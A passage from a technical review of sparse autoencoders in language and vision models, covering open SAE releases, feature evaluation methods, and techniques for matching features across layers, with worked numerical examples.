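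The open collections released since then have smaller dictionaries but cover far more of each network. One of the largest is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025). It has SAEs at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 language models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and a million features. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes Google DeepMind as saying that producing the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. The team nevertheless wrote in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had lowered the priority of basic research on tools like SAEs.

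*Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen language models. These SAEs have up to about 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. Small SAEs are now quick to train. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a training run on 50 million tokens takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor.

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released more than 80 sets of SAE weights for image models. Most are for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and the rest are for DINO, which learned from pictures without labels. Each SAE has 49,152 features and was trained on one pass through ImageNet.

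### Training on patches instead of words

An SAE uses the same equations for patch tokens as for words, but its training data are different. The version of CLIP in *Prisma* uses patches 32 pixels wide, which gives 49 patches and a class token per picture. One pass through ImageNet yields about 65 million vectors, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used for a one-layer language model. The SAE is also unlikely to learn a feature for anything that ImageNet's photographs do not show.

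The biggest difference between SAEs for vision and language models is in how many features are active. In their work on steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features per patch, with more in the centre of the picture, compared with 20 to 50 per token for the language model GPT-2. Some of the SAEs in *Prisma* are much less sparse. In the sixth layer, a token activates 1,954 features on average. That is only 4% of the dictionary, but more than twice the 768 dimensions of the space. The trivial SAE with two features per coordinate needs only about 768 active features to reconstruct the layer's activity perfectly. The sixth-layer SAE explains 98% of the variance, but with so many active features, this is weak evidence that it has found the model's own features.

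A stronger penalty makes the features sparser, but the SAE then explains less of the variance. Among the SAEs trained only on patches, the one for the eleventh layer has 89 active features per patch and explains 72% of the variance. The SAEs for the layers on either side each have more than 800 active features per patch and explain 99%. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features in TopK SAEs that forced the number of active features down, with $k$ set to 64 or 128.

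They suggest several possible reasons for the high counts. A patch may contain more information than a word, especially when about 50 patches have to describe a whole picture. Or the training methods may suit language better, since researchers developed them on language models. One could test the first explanation by training the same kind of SAE on otherwise similar models with smaller patches. If patch size is the reason, fewer features should be active per patch.

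Researchers also have to decide which tokens to train the SAE on. The class token collects information about the picture gradually across layers. In SAEs trained on CLIP's class token with an L1 penalty, about 4% of features were alive in the first layer and nearly all in the last. Some vision SAEs, including those in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), are trained mostly on class tokens. Their features describe whole pictures and may contain little information about any one patch.

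A few patch tokens are a problem for training because their vectors are unusually long, and squared error gives long vectors a lot of weight. If one vector is ten times as long as another, the same percentage error counts a hundred times as much. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained separate SAEs on such patches in the vision model DINOv2, and on registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. These SAEs matched the directions of the original vectors less well than SAEs trained on all the tokens. Language models have a similar problem that is easier to locate. The Qwen team filtered out extremely long vectors before training, and in the two models where these were most common, they occurred especially at the first token of a text.

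## What do features in image patches respond to, and how is that checked?

The curve neurons of InceptionV1 make a good first test for SAEs because researchers already know what to look for and some curve orientations have no neuron. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the features with drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that had no neuron.

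Another neuron in the same layer, 3b:359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an SAE error. To check, Gorton trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which fits the suspicion. However, an L1 penalty penalises total activation, so it favours one closely fitting feature over two that represent a curve together, regardless of how the network itself represents curves.

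Gorton looked at examples from ten bands of activation, not just the strongest. But Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples without estimating how many features are this clear.

### Labelling thousands of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, from September 2025, covers far more features. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: a ViT-Base classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. They then randomly drew 640 visualisations per layer from features and neurons, and rated each without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. "Yes, interpretable" scored 1, "maybe" ½ and "no" 0. Sixteen students with no background in interpretability also rated visualisations in the same way.

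Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in the network, so they may have been a weaker baseline than MLP neurons would have been. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where features often responded to things that take effort to recognise, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

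The researchers also labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's labels. Features for colours and lines were common in early layers, and features for objects were common in late ones. The categories included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable" because some features still responded to several unrelated things or to nothing anyone could identify.

Raters saw the patches that activated a feature most, as well as the whole images. Seeing the patches matters in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch and the full photograph gives little clue why. Because the patches were chosen for high activation, the ratings mostly concern strong activations. Raters could answer "yes" for a feature that resembles neuron B in the wheel example, which looked pure only when it fired strongly.

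The early feature for L-shaped corners depends on the patch grid, so it misses a corner that straddles several patches. A convolutional network avoids this problem because its window slides across the image, but in a vision transformer each patch token starts with only a fragment of such a corner. An accurate name for the corner feature has to include the corner's place within the patch. The forehead feature, several layers later, depends much less on exact appearance, since it responds to animals that can look quite different from one another.

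The researchers tested two groups of features more systematically. To test the curve features, they drew images with a curve in each patch and varied the angle and curvature. Each curve feature in the second layer was active around one angle, and together the features covered all angles. This is good evidence that the features are named correctly, because the researchers controlled what was in the patch.

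Other features respond to where a patch is. To find them, the researchers calculated how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature is active there. If $q_p$ is the share of images in which the feature is active at position $p$, $q$ is its average over all $T$ positions, the measure is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[q_p \ln\frac{q_p}{q} + (1-q_p)\ln\frac{1-q_p}{1-q}\right].$$

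The mutual information between a feature's activity and a patch's position is zero if the feature is equally likely to be active anywhere. It is about 0.26 for a feature that is active in every patch of one of the 14 rows and nowhere else, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Position features in early layers were active in particular rows, columns or patches, while those in later layers were active over more diffuse areas. A position feature can be perfectly selective for location and still be active on patches showing sky, fur or brick.

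### When the patch is not what the feature responds to

Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active on a patch that does not show the thing it represents. A feature that is active on patches showing a dog may depend on the whole animal or just on the texture of its fur.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested how much features in CLIP's final layer depend on context. They took two overlapping crops of the same picture, with one shifted one patch down and one patch to the right of the other. In the version of CLIP with a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the positions of those patches in the grid and in a strip along the edges. If a feature responds to the content of a patch, it should be active on that content in both crops.

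For each feature, Ro and colleagues used the five images that activated it most. They measured the shortest average distance the activity in one crop would have to move to match the activity in the other. They then divided this distance by the diagonal of the shared grid, which is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. For example, if all of a feature's activity moves five patches sideways, the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. The cutoff for this model was 0.14, which corresponds to an average move of about 2.6 patches.

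Of the model's 24,576 features, 29% scored above the cutoff and counted as unstable, compared with 15% and 32% in two larger versions of CLIP. The unstable features were active mainly on the patch tokens with unusually long vectors, which also cause trouble in SAE training. In the smallest model, their average activation was 83 on those tokens and less than 2 on the others. Earlier research found that such tokens tend to appear in plain background areas and hold information about the whole image. A heatmap of an unstable feature may therefore highlight a piece of sky that has nothing to do with what the feature represents.

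Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting it from the patch tokens and training linear classifiers on what was left. In the smallest model, removing the stable features lowered the score for dividing a scene into labelled regions from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the unstable ones barely changed the score (26.0). Scene labelling results were similar in three other families of vision transformer. Results for whole-image classification were less consistent. In the highest-resolution CLIP model, removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

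A stable feature may still depend on context. In the smaller model, the shift replaces only 27 of 196 patches, so most patches keep nearly all of their surroundings. A feature that is active on the sky beside an aeroplane would probably stay active on that piece of sky in both crops. A stricter test would keep the patch and replace everything else.

### Putting a number on selectivity

The most widely used measure for vision SAEs is the Monosemanticity Score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another, as judged by a separate vision model. Let $a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$. The paper describes the score as a weighted average, which would be

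$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 1 and ½ on three images. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. The three pairs have weights of 1, ½ and ½, so the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2, or 0.5.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which greatly lowers the scores of sparse features. If the same feature is inactive on 97 other images, there are 4,950 pairs, and the score drops from 0.5 to 0.0002. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for sparse features, which are possible only with the weighted average.

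Those scores also come from the highest-scoring feature in each SAE, not a typical one. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best feature in the widest SAEs scored 1.00. With more than 65,000 features in a dictionary, a single feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would be enough to produce a score of 1.00.

People tend to agree with the score when the scores differ a lot. In 1,000 comparisons, 71 participants chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but 56% when they differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing.

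A more basic problem with using the score for patches is that it compares whole images. A feature active only on wheels would score badly if the wheels belonged to bicycles, trains and wheelchairs in very different scenes, while a feature active on random parts of street scenes could score well. The paper's main results come from class tokens, where comparing whole images makes more sense.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether the score differs between trained and untrained SAEs. The average over all features barely changed, even when they replaced the SAE's output with random activations. The score may still help to pick out individual features, but a high average is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything from training.

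Klotz and colleagues compared features with human labels for the attributes of birds in photographs, such as "striped belly", and for the objects in everyday scenes. They scored the matches with F1, which combines precision and recall. They also let up to three features stand for one attribute, since a sparse autoencoder might have one feature for stripes and another for the belly. These groups matched the labels better than single features did, but much worse than classifiers trained directly on the labels. The study used whole-image vectors, so its results give little evidence of where in the picture a feature is active.

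### Tests on patches

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained their SAEs on patches. They tested three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. To score a feature, they divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and used a model to caption each square. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five images, used it to generate a proposed description of the feature, and then had it predict activations on ten other images from that description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

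The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a control test, shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the captions carry some information. In a survey of 16 people that covered two features, the language model's scores correlated at 0.62 with people's scores across 14 images, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

It is unclear how much the features themselves are responsible for the low scores. Each captioned square covers about a dozen ViT patches, so a caption would probably miss a small corner inside one of them. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the captioner and the language model also lower the score. Their ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse, with about half of their features active on each patch, as in the trivial SAE with two features per coordinate.

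Chiaburu and colleagues also found Monosemanticity Scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, far below those in the earlier work. They used patches rather than whole-image vectors, but the printed formula may also contribute, because dividing by all pairs would lower scores most for the sparsest SAEs. The sparsest kind did score lowest on every combination of model and dataset, yet it scored highest on six of the nine by the caption-based measure. Someone choosing an SAE could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

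Some evidence also suggests that features are less selective for images than for text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one SAE on both the image patches and the words inside a vision-language model. At the fifteenth layer, its average Monosemanticity Score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because similarity between photographs and similarity between passages of text may not be on the same scale.

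In one example, Liao and colleagues searched for the feature that best overlapped a park bench, and the one they found was also active on the surrounding grass. Because they chose it for having the best overlap, it may not have been a bench feature. They attribute such spillover to SAEs treating each patch separately. When they trained an SAE to use the same features across patches that belong together, the average overlap with coherent regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594.

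### Features that are active on noise

All of these measures use pictures that contain something to recognise. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) instead fed CLIP 1.3 million images of random noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then found the ImageNet photographs that most activated each feature. Many features had a clear theme, in that the class names of their top 16 photographs were very similar in meaning.

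Some of these features also influenced the model's answers. Suresh and colleagues added a feature's direction to CLIP's activations for 32 unrelated photographs and counted the feature as steerable only if the model then gave all 32 that feature's label. A minority of features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLIP imposes familiar concepts on meaningless input. A feature's top photographs alone are weaker evidence for this, because a random direction in the same layer might also pick out photographs with a common theme. Scoring random directions the same way would show how much the SAE adds. Either way, a feature whose top photographs all show one kind of object can also be active on an image that contains no objects.

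A second experiment used SAEs trained on ordinary photographs. When Suresh and colleagues cut pictures into pieces and shuffled them, more features became active, especially in the middle layers, and smaller pieces had a larger effect. The new edges created by the cuts could explain some of the increase. But if middle-layer features detected only intact objects and scenes, we would expect fewer of them to be active in a scrambled picture.

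### Changing the picture or the feature

When properties usually occur together, you can't tell which one a feature responds to by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give the example of two features that are active on nearly the same patches of the same images. One represents whether a pattern is present, and the other how dense it is. Researchers can separate such properties by editing the image, which tests what makes a feature active, or by editing the feature, which tests how it affects the rest of the model.

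Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain belly to a striped one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They checked the edits, then measured how often the features matched to that attribute or object switched on or off as expected. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test.

The test also exposed a problem with larger dictionaries. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, increasing the dictionary from 128 to 2,048 features improved the match with the annotations, but the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that happens to be active on birds with striped bellies, perhaps because it responds to a species that has them. Such a feature matches the labels well but may not react when the stripes are edited out.

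Gu and colleagues changed the feature. If a patch token is $h$ and feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, they replace the token with

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1) f_i d_i.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The researchers add only the resulting change, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. They edit the patches where the feature is most active, run the rest of the network, and use a separate decoder to turn the patch tokens back into a picture. A person can then see whether the spots on a bird vanish or just become sparser.

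To test whether these pictures help, the researchers gave an AI model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new images activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The results below are for features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
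| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures improved predictions slightly for birds, where small differences matter, but worsened them on ImageNet. Adding ordinary images with low activation helped more in both cases. The written descriptions gave their weakest result on birds, 13 points above chance, even though Gu and colleagues had excluded features that were active on many images or mostly on backgrounds. A short label can leave out much of what the images show about a feature. The edited pictures are also limited, because they depend partly on what the decoder has learned to generate.

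Researchers can also check features without the decoder, by changing them and seeing how the model's answer changes. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *VisualScratchpad* with a model that answers questions about images. The model described a duck when shown the optical illusion that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, although features for rabbits were active too. When the researchers switched off the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. In another case, the model wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".

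These are selected cases, but they test whether a feature has the effect its label suggests, which top images cannot show. A label may still be right even if switching off that single feature has no effect. Lim and colleagues note that a concept can reappear through a related feature, so they group features with similar activity and switch off the whole group.

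## How is a feature followed from one layer to the next?

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, starting from random weights, so the numbering of its features is arbitrary. Feature 12 in layer 5 might respond to wheels and feature 12 in layer 6 to fur. If layer 6 also has a wheel feature, it could be any of the thousands of features in that layer's SAE. To follow a feature through the network, researchers have to find its counterpart in each layer's SAE, if it has one.

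The residual stream makes a counterpart likely, because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. If the vector after layer 5 includes the wheel direction with a strength of 2, the vector after layer 6 includes it too, unless layer 6 cancels it. The SAE for layer 6 therefore trains on many vectors with the same wheel component and will probably learn a similar direction.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) compared the vectors of adjacent layers in language models and found them fairly similar, especially in larger models. The comparison left out each layer's average vector because vectors tend to grow longer with depth. As a vector grows, a component of constant strength makes up a smaller share of it. Most research on matching features between layers uses language models, but the patch tokens of a vision transformer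 have the same kind of residual stream.

### Comparing directions

The simplest method compares the directions in the two decoders. Each direction has length 1, so the cosine of the angle between feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in the next is just their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j.$$

The counterpart of feature $j$ is the earlier feature whose direction has the highest cosine with the direction of $j$. Finding it requires the weights of the two SAEs but no data. The squared cosine is the share of the later direction's squared length that lies along the earlier direction.

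Suppose we look up a wheel feature from layer 6 in the dictionary for layer 5. Its best match has a cosine similarity of 0.95, so it accounts for 90% of the wheel feature's squared length. The wheel feature is probably the same feature carried forward from layer 5.

A bicycle feature has two predecessors, one for wheels and one for thin metal tubes, each with a cosine of 0.6 to it. If the two are orthogonal, each accounts for 36% of the bicycle feature's squared length, and together they account for 72%. The other 28% is new or comes from elsewhere. Keeping only the best match would miss half of what the two predecessors explain. The shares can be added only because the predecessors are orthogonal. If they had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, they would overlap and together explain 48%.

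The last feature has no predecessor with a cosine above 0.3, so no single one accounts for more than 9% of its squared length. The feature may be new in layer 6, combine many earlier features, or continue one that the SAE for layer 5 failed to learn. A cosine of 0.3 is still higher than chance would produce. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 49,152 other random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

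### Pairing features one to one

Two later features can have the same best match. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, ruled this out with a method called SAE Match, which pairs every feature in one layer with exactly one feature in the other. In its simplest form, it chooses the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between directions:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\|^2.$$

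For directions of length 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of the cosines. Suppose features A and B have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with earlier feature 1, and 0.7 and 0.1 with earlier feature 2. Pairing A with feature 1, its best match, would leave B with feature 2, for a total of 1.0. The method instead pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, for a total of 1.5.

Balagansky and colleagues also multiplied each direction by its feature's JumpReLU threshold before matching. The thresholds rise as the vectors get longer, so this step accounts for differences of scale between layers. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer, and had a language model judge whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing.

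Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the share began to rise after the tenth. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAE for layer 2 averages 141 active features per token, while the one for layer 3 averages 59. Choosing SAEs with more similar counts improved the matches. When they matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those in later layers, the similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

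One can also match distant layers by chaining the pairings between neighbouring layers, but the errors build up. If a direction kept a cosine of 0.95 with the previous one at every step and always turned towards a new dimension, its cosine with the original would be 0.77 after five steps and 0.60 after ten. In the experiments, chained pairings worked for nearby layers but diverged from direct pairings for layers further apart.

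In another test, the researchers skipped a layer. They took the features active before the layer, replaced each with its match after the layer, and rebuilt the vector from those matches. From about the tenth layer on, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But using the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier vector, with no matching, worked about as well, so the result supports the matches less than it seems to.

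A one-to-one pairing also cannot represent two of the three fates in the example. It would give the bicycle feature only one of its predecessors and assign a predecessor to the feature that has none. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one.

### Feature-flow graphs

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues dropped the one-to-one rule and also looked for the origins of new features. They took the decoder vector of each feature in the residual stream after a layer and found its highest cosine similarity to the decoder vectors in each of three other dictionaries, which covered the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output.

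A high cosine with the earlier residual stream alone suggests that the feature passed through unchanged. If the cosine with a block's output is also high, the block probably modified an existing feature. If only the block's output has a high cosine, the block may have created the feature. When all three cosines are low, this method cannot explain the feature's origin. Repeating the search layer by layer produces a feature-flow graph.

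To check these categories on Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues took active features from four collections of text and code, and recorded which of their best matches were active on the same token. The largest group of features had no active match, which the researchers suggest may be because some features are active sporadically or because the matching made errors. In roughly the last ten layers, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer seemed to come from the MLP block alone. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens, so its origin is not fixed.

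One of their graphs starts from a particle physics feature in layer 24 and runs back to layer 0. Most labels along the way concern particle physics and measurement. The layer 7 feature has a cosine of only 0.3 with its predecessor in the residual stream, a dark matter feature, but 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the MLP block added the theme of measurement to an existing feature. By the squared cosine, the MLP feature accounts for 67% of the direction and the dark matter feature for 9%, so calling the feature new would be just as reasonable. By layer 0, the label is about neglect or care in family relationships. Every feature has a best match, however poor, so a chain can continue long after its features stop resembling the one it started from.

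An alternative compares the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder row. If $e'_j$ is that row, an earlier feature with strength $f_i$ adds

$$f_i\,(e'_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the raw score of feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues used this map in 2024 to connect transcoders. It estimates how much the earlier feature helps to activate the later one, while the decoder cosine measures how similar their contributions to the vector are. The two can disagree, because the encoder rows of similar features often point further apart than their directions do. When Laptev and colleagues used different maps to predict layer 15 of Gemma from layer 14, keeping the single best decoder cosine worked best.

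### Comparing activity

Two features can also match because they are active on the same tokens, whatever their directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared the features of each pair of neighbouring layers. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation of the two features' strengths,

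$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_i, f'_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma'_j$ are the standard deviations. It is 1 if the strengths always rise and fall in proportion.

They also used three measures that depend only on whether a feature is active. Suppose a wheel feature in one layer is active on 100 patches, a bicycle wheel feature in the next layer is active on 50, and both are active on 48. Jaccard similarity, the same overlap score as in Network Dissection, is 48/102, or 0.47. Necessity is the share of the later feature's patches on which the earlier one is active, here 48/50, or 0.96. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's patches on which the later one is active, here 48/100, or 0.48. High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the later feature is a specialised version of the earlier one.

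Balcells and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2. A feature for the word "evidence" in many contexts led to one for evidence in court. They also found features that behave like logic gates. The feature for Estonia in layer 2 was almost never active unless two earlier features, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names, were both active. A feature for "Life" was active whenever either of two narrower features was.

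An experimenter judged pairs of feature descriptions at different correlations and chose 0.95 as the threshold for counting two features as the same. At this threshold, a feature for panic persisted through the first several layers, but more than half of features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. The researchers also checked whether the next layer's reconstruction error, the part of the activations that its SAE fails to capture, still contained the features that disappeared. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

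These figures depend heavily on the threshold. If a feature's correlation with its successor is 0.9, the first is counted as disappearing and the second as appearing, though many people would call them the same feature. Researchers also don't agree on which measure to use. Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity between decoder vectors early on and dropped it as unpromising, while Laptev and colleagues made it their main method.

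The activity measures revealed some wrong labels. One feature was labeled "padding or cushioning", but its close match in the next layer led the researchers to look again, and they found that it responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

### Matching distant layers

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use both activity and geometry to match features. They argue that decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different set of vectors. Their method represents a feature by the tokens that activate it most, each weighted by how strongly it activates the feature. To compare features from two layers, they take the vectors for both sets of tokens from the same layer.

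The distance between two features is then the least effort needed to turn one weighted set into the other. If $C_{pq}$ is the cost of moving weight from token $p$ to token $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ the amount moved, the distance is

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}.$$

The amounts leaving each token must add up to its weight for the first feature, and the amounts arriving at each token must add up to its weight for the second. This is an optimal transport problem, and $D$ is a Wasserstein distance. Two wheel features can be close even if their top patches come from different photographs, as long as the patches have similar vectors.

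Cao and colleagues tested 100 matches for each pair of layers. A language model described each feature from the tokens that activated it, then judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table gives the share of matches it judged similar.

| Layers | Optimal transport | Best decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
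| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% |

The new method is only slightly better on GPT-2, where the SAEs were trained on the residual stream. It is much better on Gemma, where they were trained on the outputs of MLP blocks. Each of these outputs is only what one block adds to the running total in the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect a concept to keep the same direction from one layer to the next.

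The test also favours optimal transport, because the descriptions come from the same kind of evidence the method uses to find matches. Another test replaced features with their matches and measured how well the language model predicted text. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the losses were almost identical, at 3.775 for optimal transport and 3.774 for the best cosine.

On GPT-2's residual stream, every method matched features poorly across six layers. Chaining matches through the layers in between gave even worse results, with only 7 or 8% of matches accepted. A long chain of matches is therefore poor evidence that the features at its two ends represent the same thing, even if each individual match looks plausible.

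### Dictionaries that span layers

Training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute, and the SAEs often learn redundant features, as *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A single dictionary for all layers removes the need to match features between them afterwards.

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE, called a multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate training example. Its equations are the same as those of an ordinary TopK SAE. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, so one can plot its strength layer by layer. The researchers expected features to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

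Over 10 million tokens, most features were indeed active at several layers. On any one token, however, a feature was usually active at a single layer. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated a feature's activity on a token as a distribution over layers. If feature $j$ has strength $f_j(x_{t,\ell})$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

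If a feature is active only in layer 3 on half of its tokens and only in layer 9 on the other half, always with the same strength, the variance of its layer is 9 over all its tokens but zero on any one token. In the language models studied, the variance within a token was about 1 to 10% of a feature's variance over all tokens. A typical feature's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance over all features, so features were far from tied to particular layers.

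This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features pass unchanged along the residual stream. Lawson and colleagues attribute it to drift in how the model represents information, but the overall pattern remained when they translated each layer's vectors towards the form used in the final layer. Part of the effect could also come from TopK, which kept only 32 features per vector, so a feature that persisted but weakened would drop out once 32 others were stronger. The SAE's reconstructions left about 10% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

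Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, allow the direction to change. Their crosscoder reads a token's vectors $a^{\ell}$ from all layers at once and computes one set of strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

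Each feature has its own decoder vector $d^{\ell}_i$ for every layer, and the vectors can differ in length as well as direction. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell}\|^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \|d^{\ell}_i\|.$$

The penalty discourages long vectors in layers where a feature contributes little, so the vector lengths indicate where the feature is present. Features in different layers count as the same in a multi-layer SAE if they have the same direction, and in a crosscoder if they are active on the same inputs.

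Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the separate SAEs learned many of the same features. But at large computing budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature was strong.

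An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues helps to explain the drift. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the block, those present only in its output, and those shared by both. The shared features often had quite different directions in the two places. MLP blocks seem to write many features along a new direction without changing what those features respond to. Matching features by decoder cosine would miss some of these pairs.

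A crosscoder can also make a graph much smaller. Suppose two concepts persist through five layers and combine in the third to form another, which persists through the fifth. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, but an ideal crosscoder would need only three. For these graphs, Lindsey and colleagues prefer a version in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so a later layer cannot influence an earlier one.

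The drawback is that a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength per token for all layers. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar design because they could no longer see a feature become active at one layer and stop at another. A crosscoder can show that a feature is usually present in layers 4 to 9, but not that it disappeared after layer 6 on a particular patch.

### How features move during training

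The same methods can follow features through training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (August 2026) did this for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and trained SAEs with 960 features on the class token at different layers and epochs.

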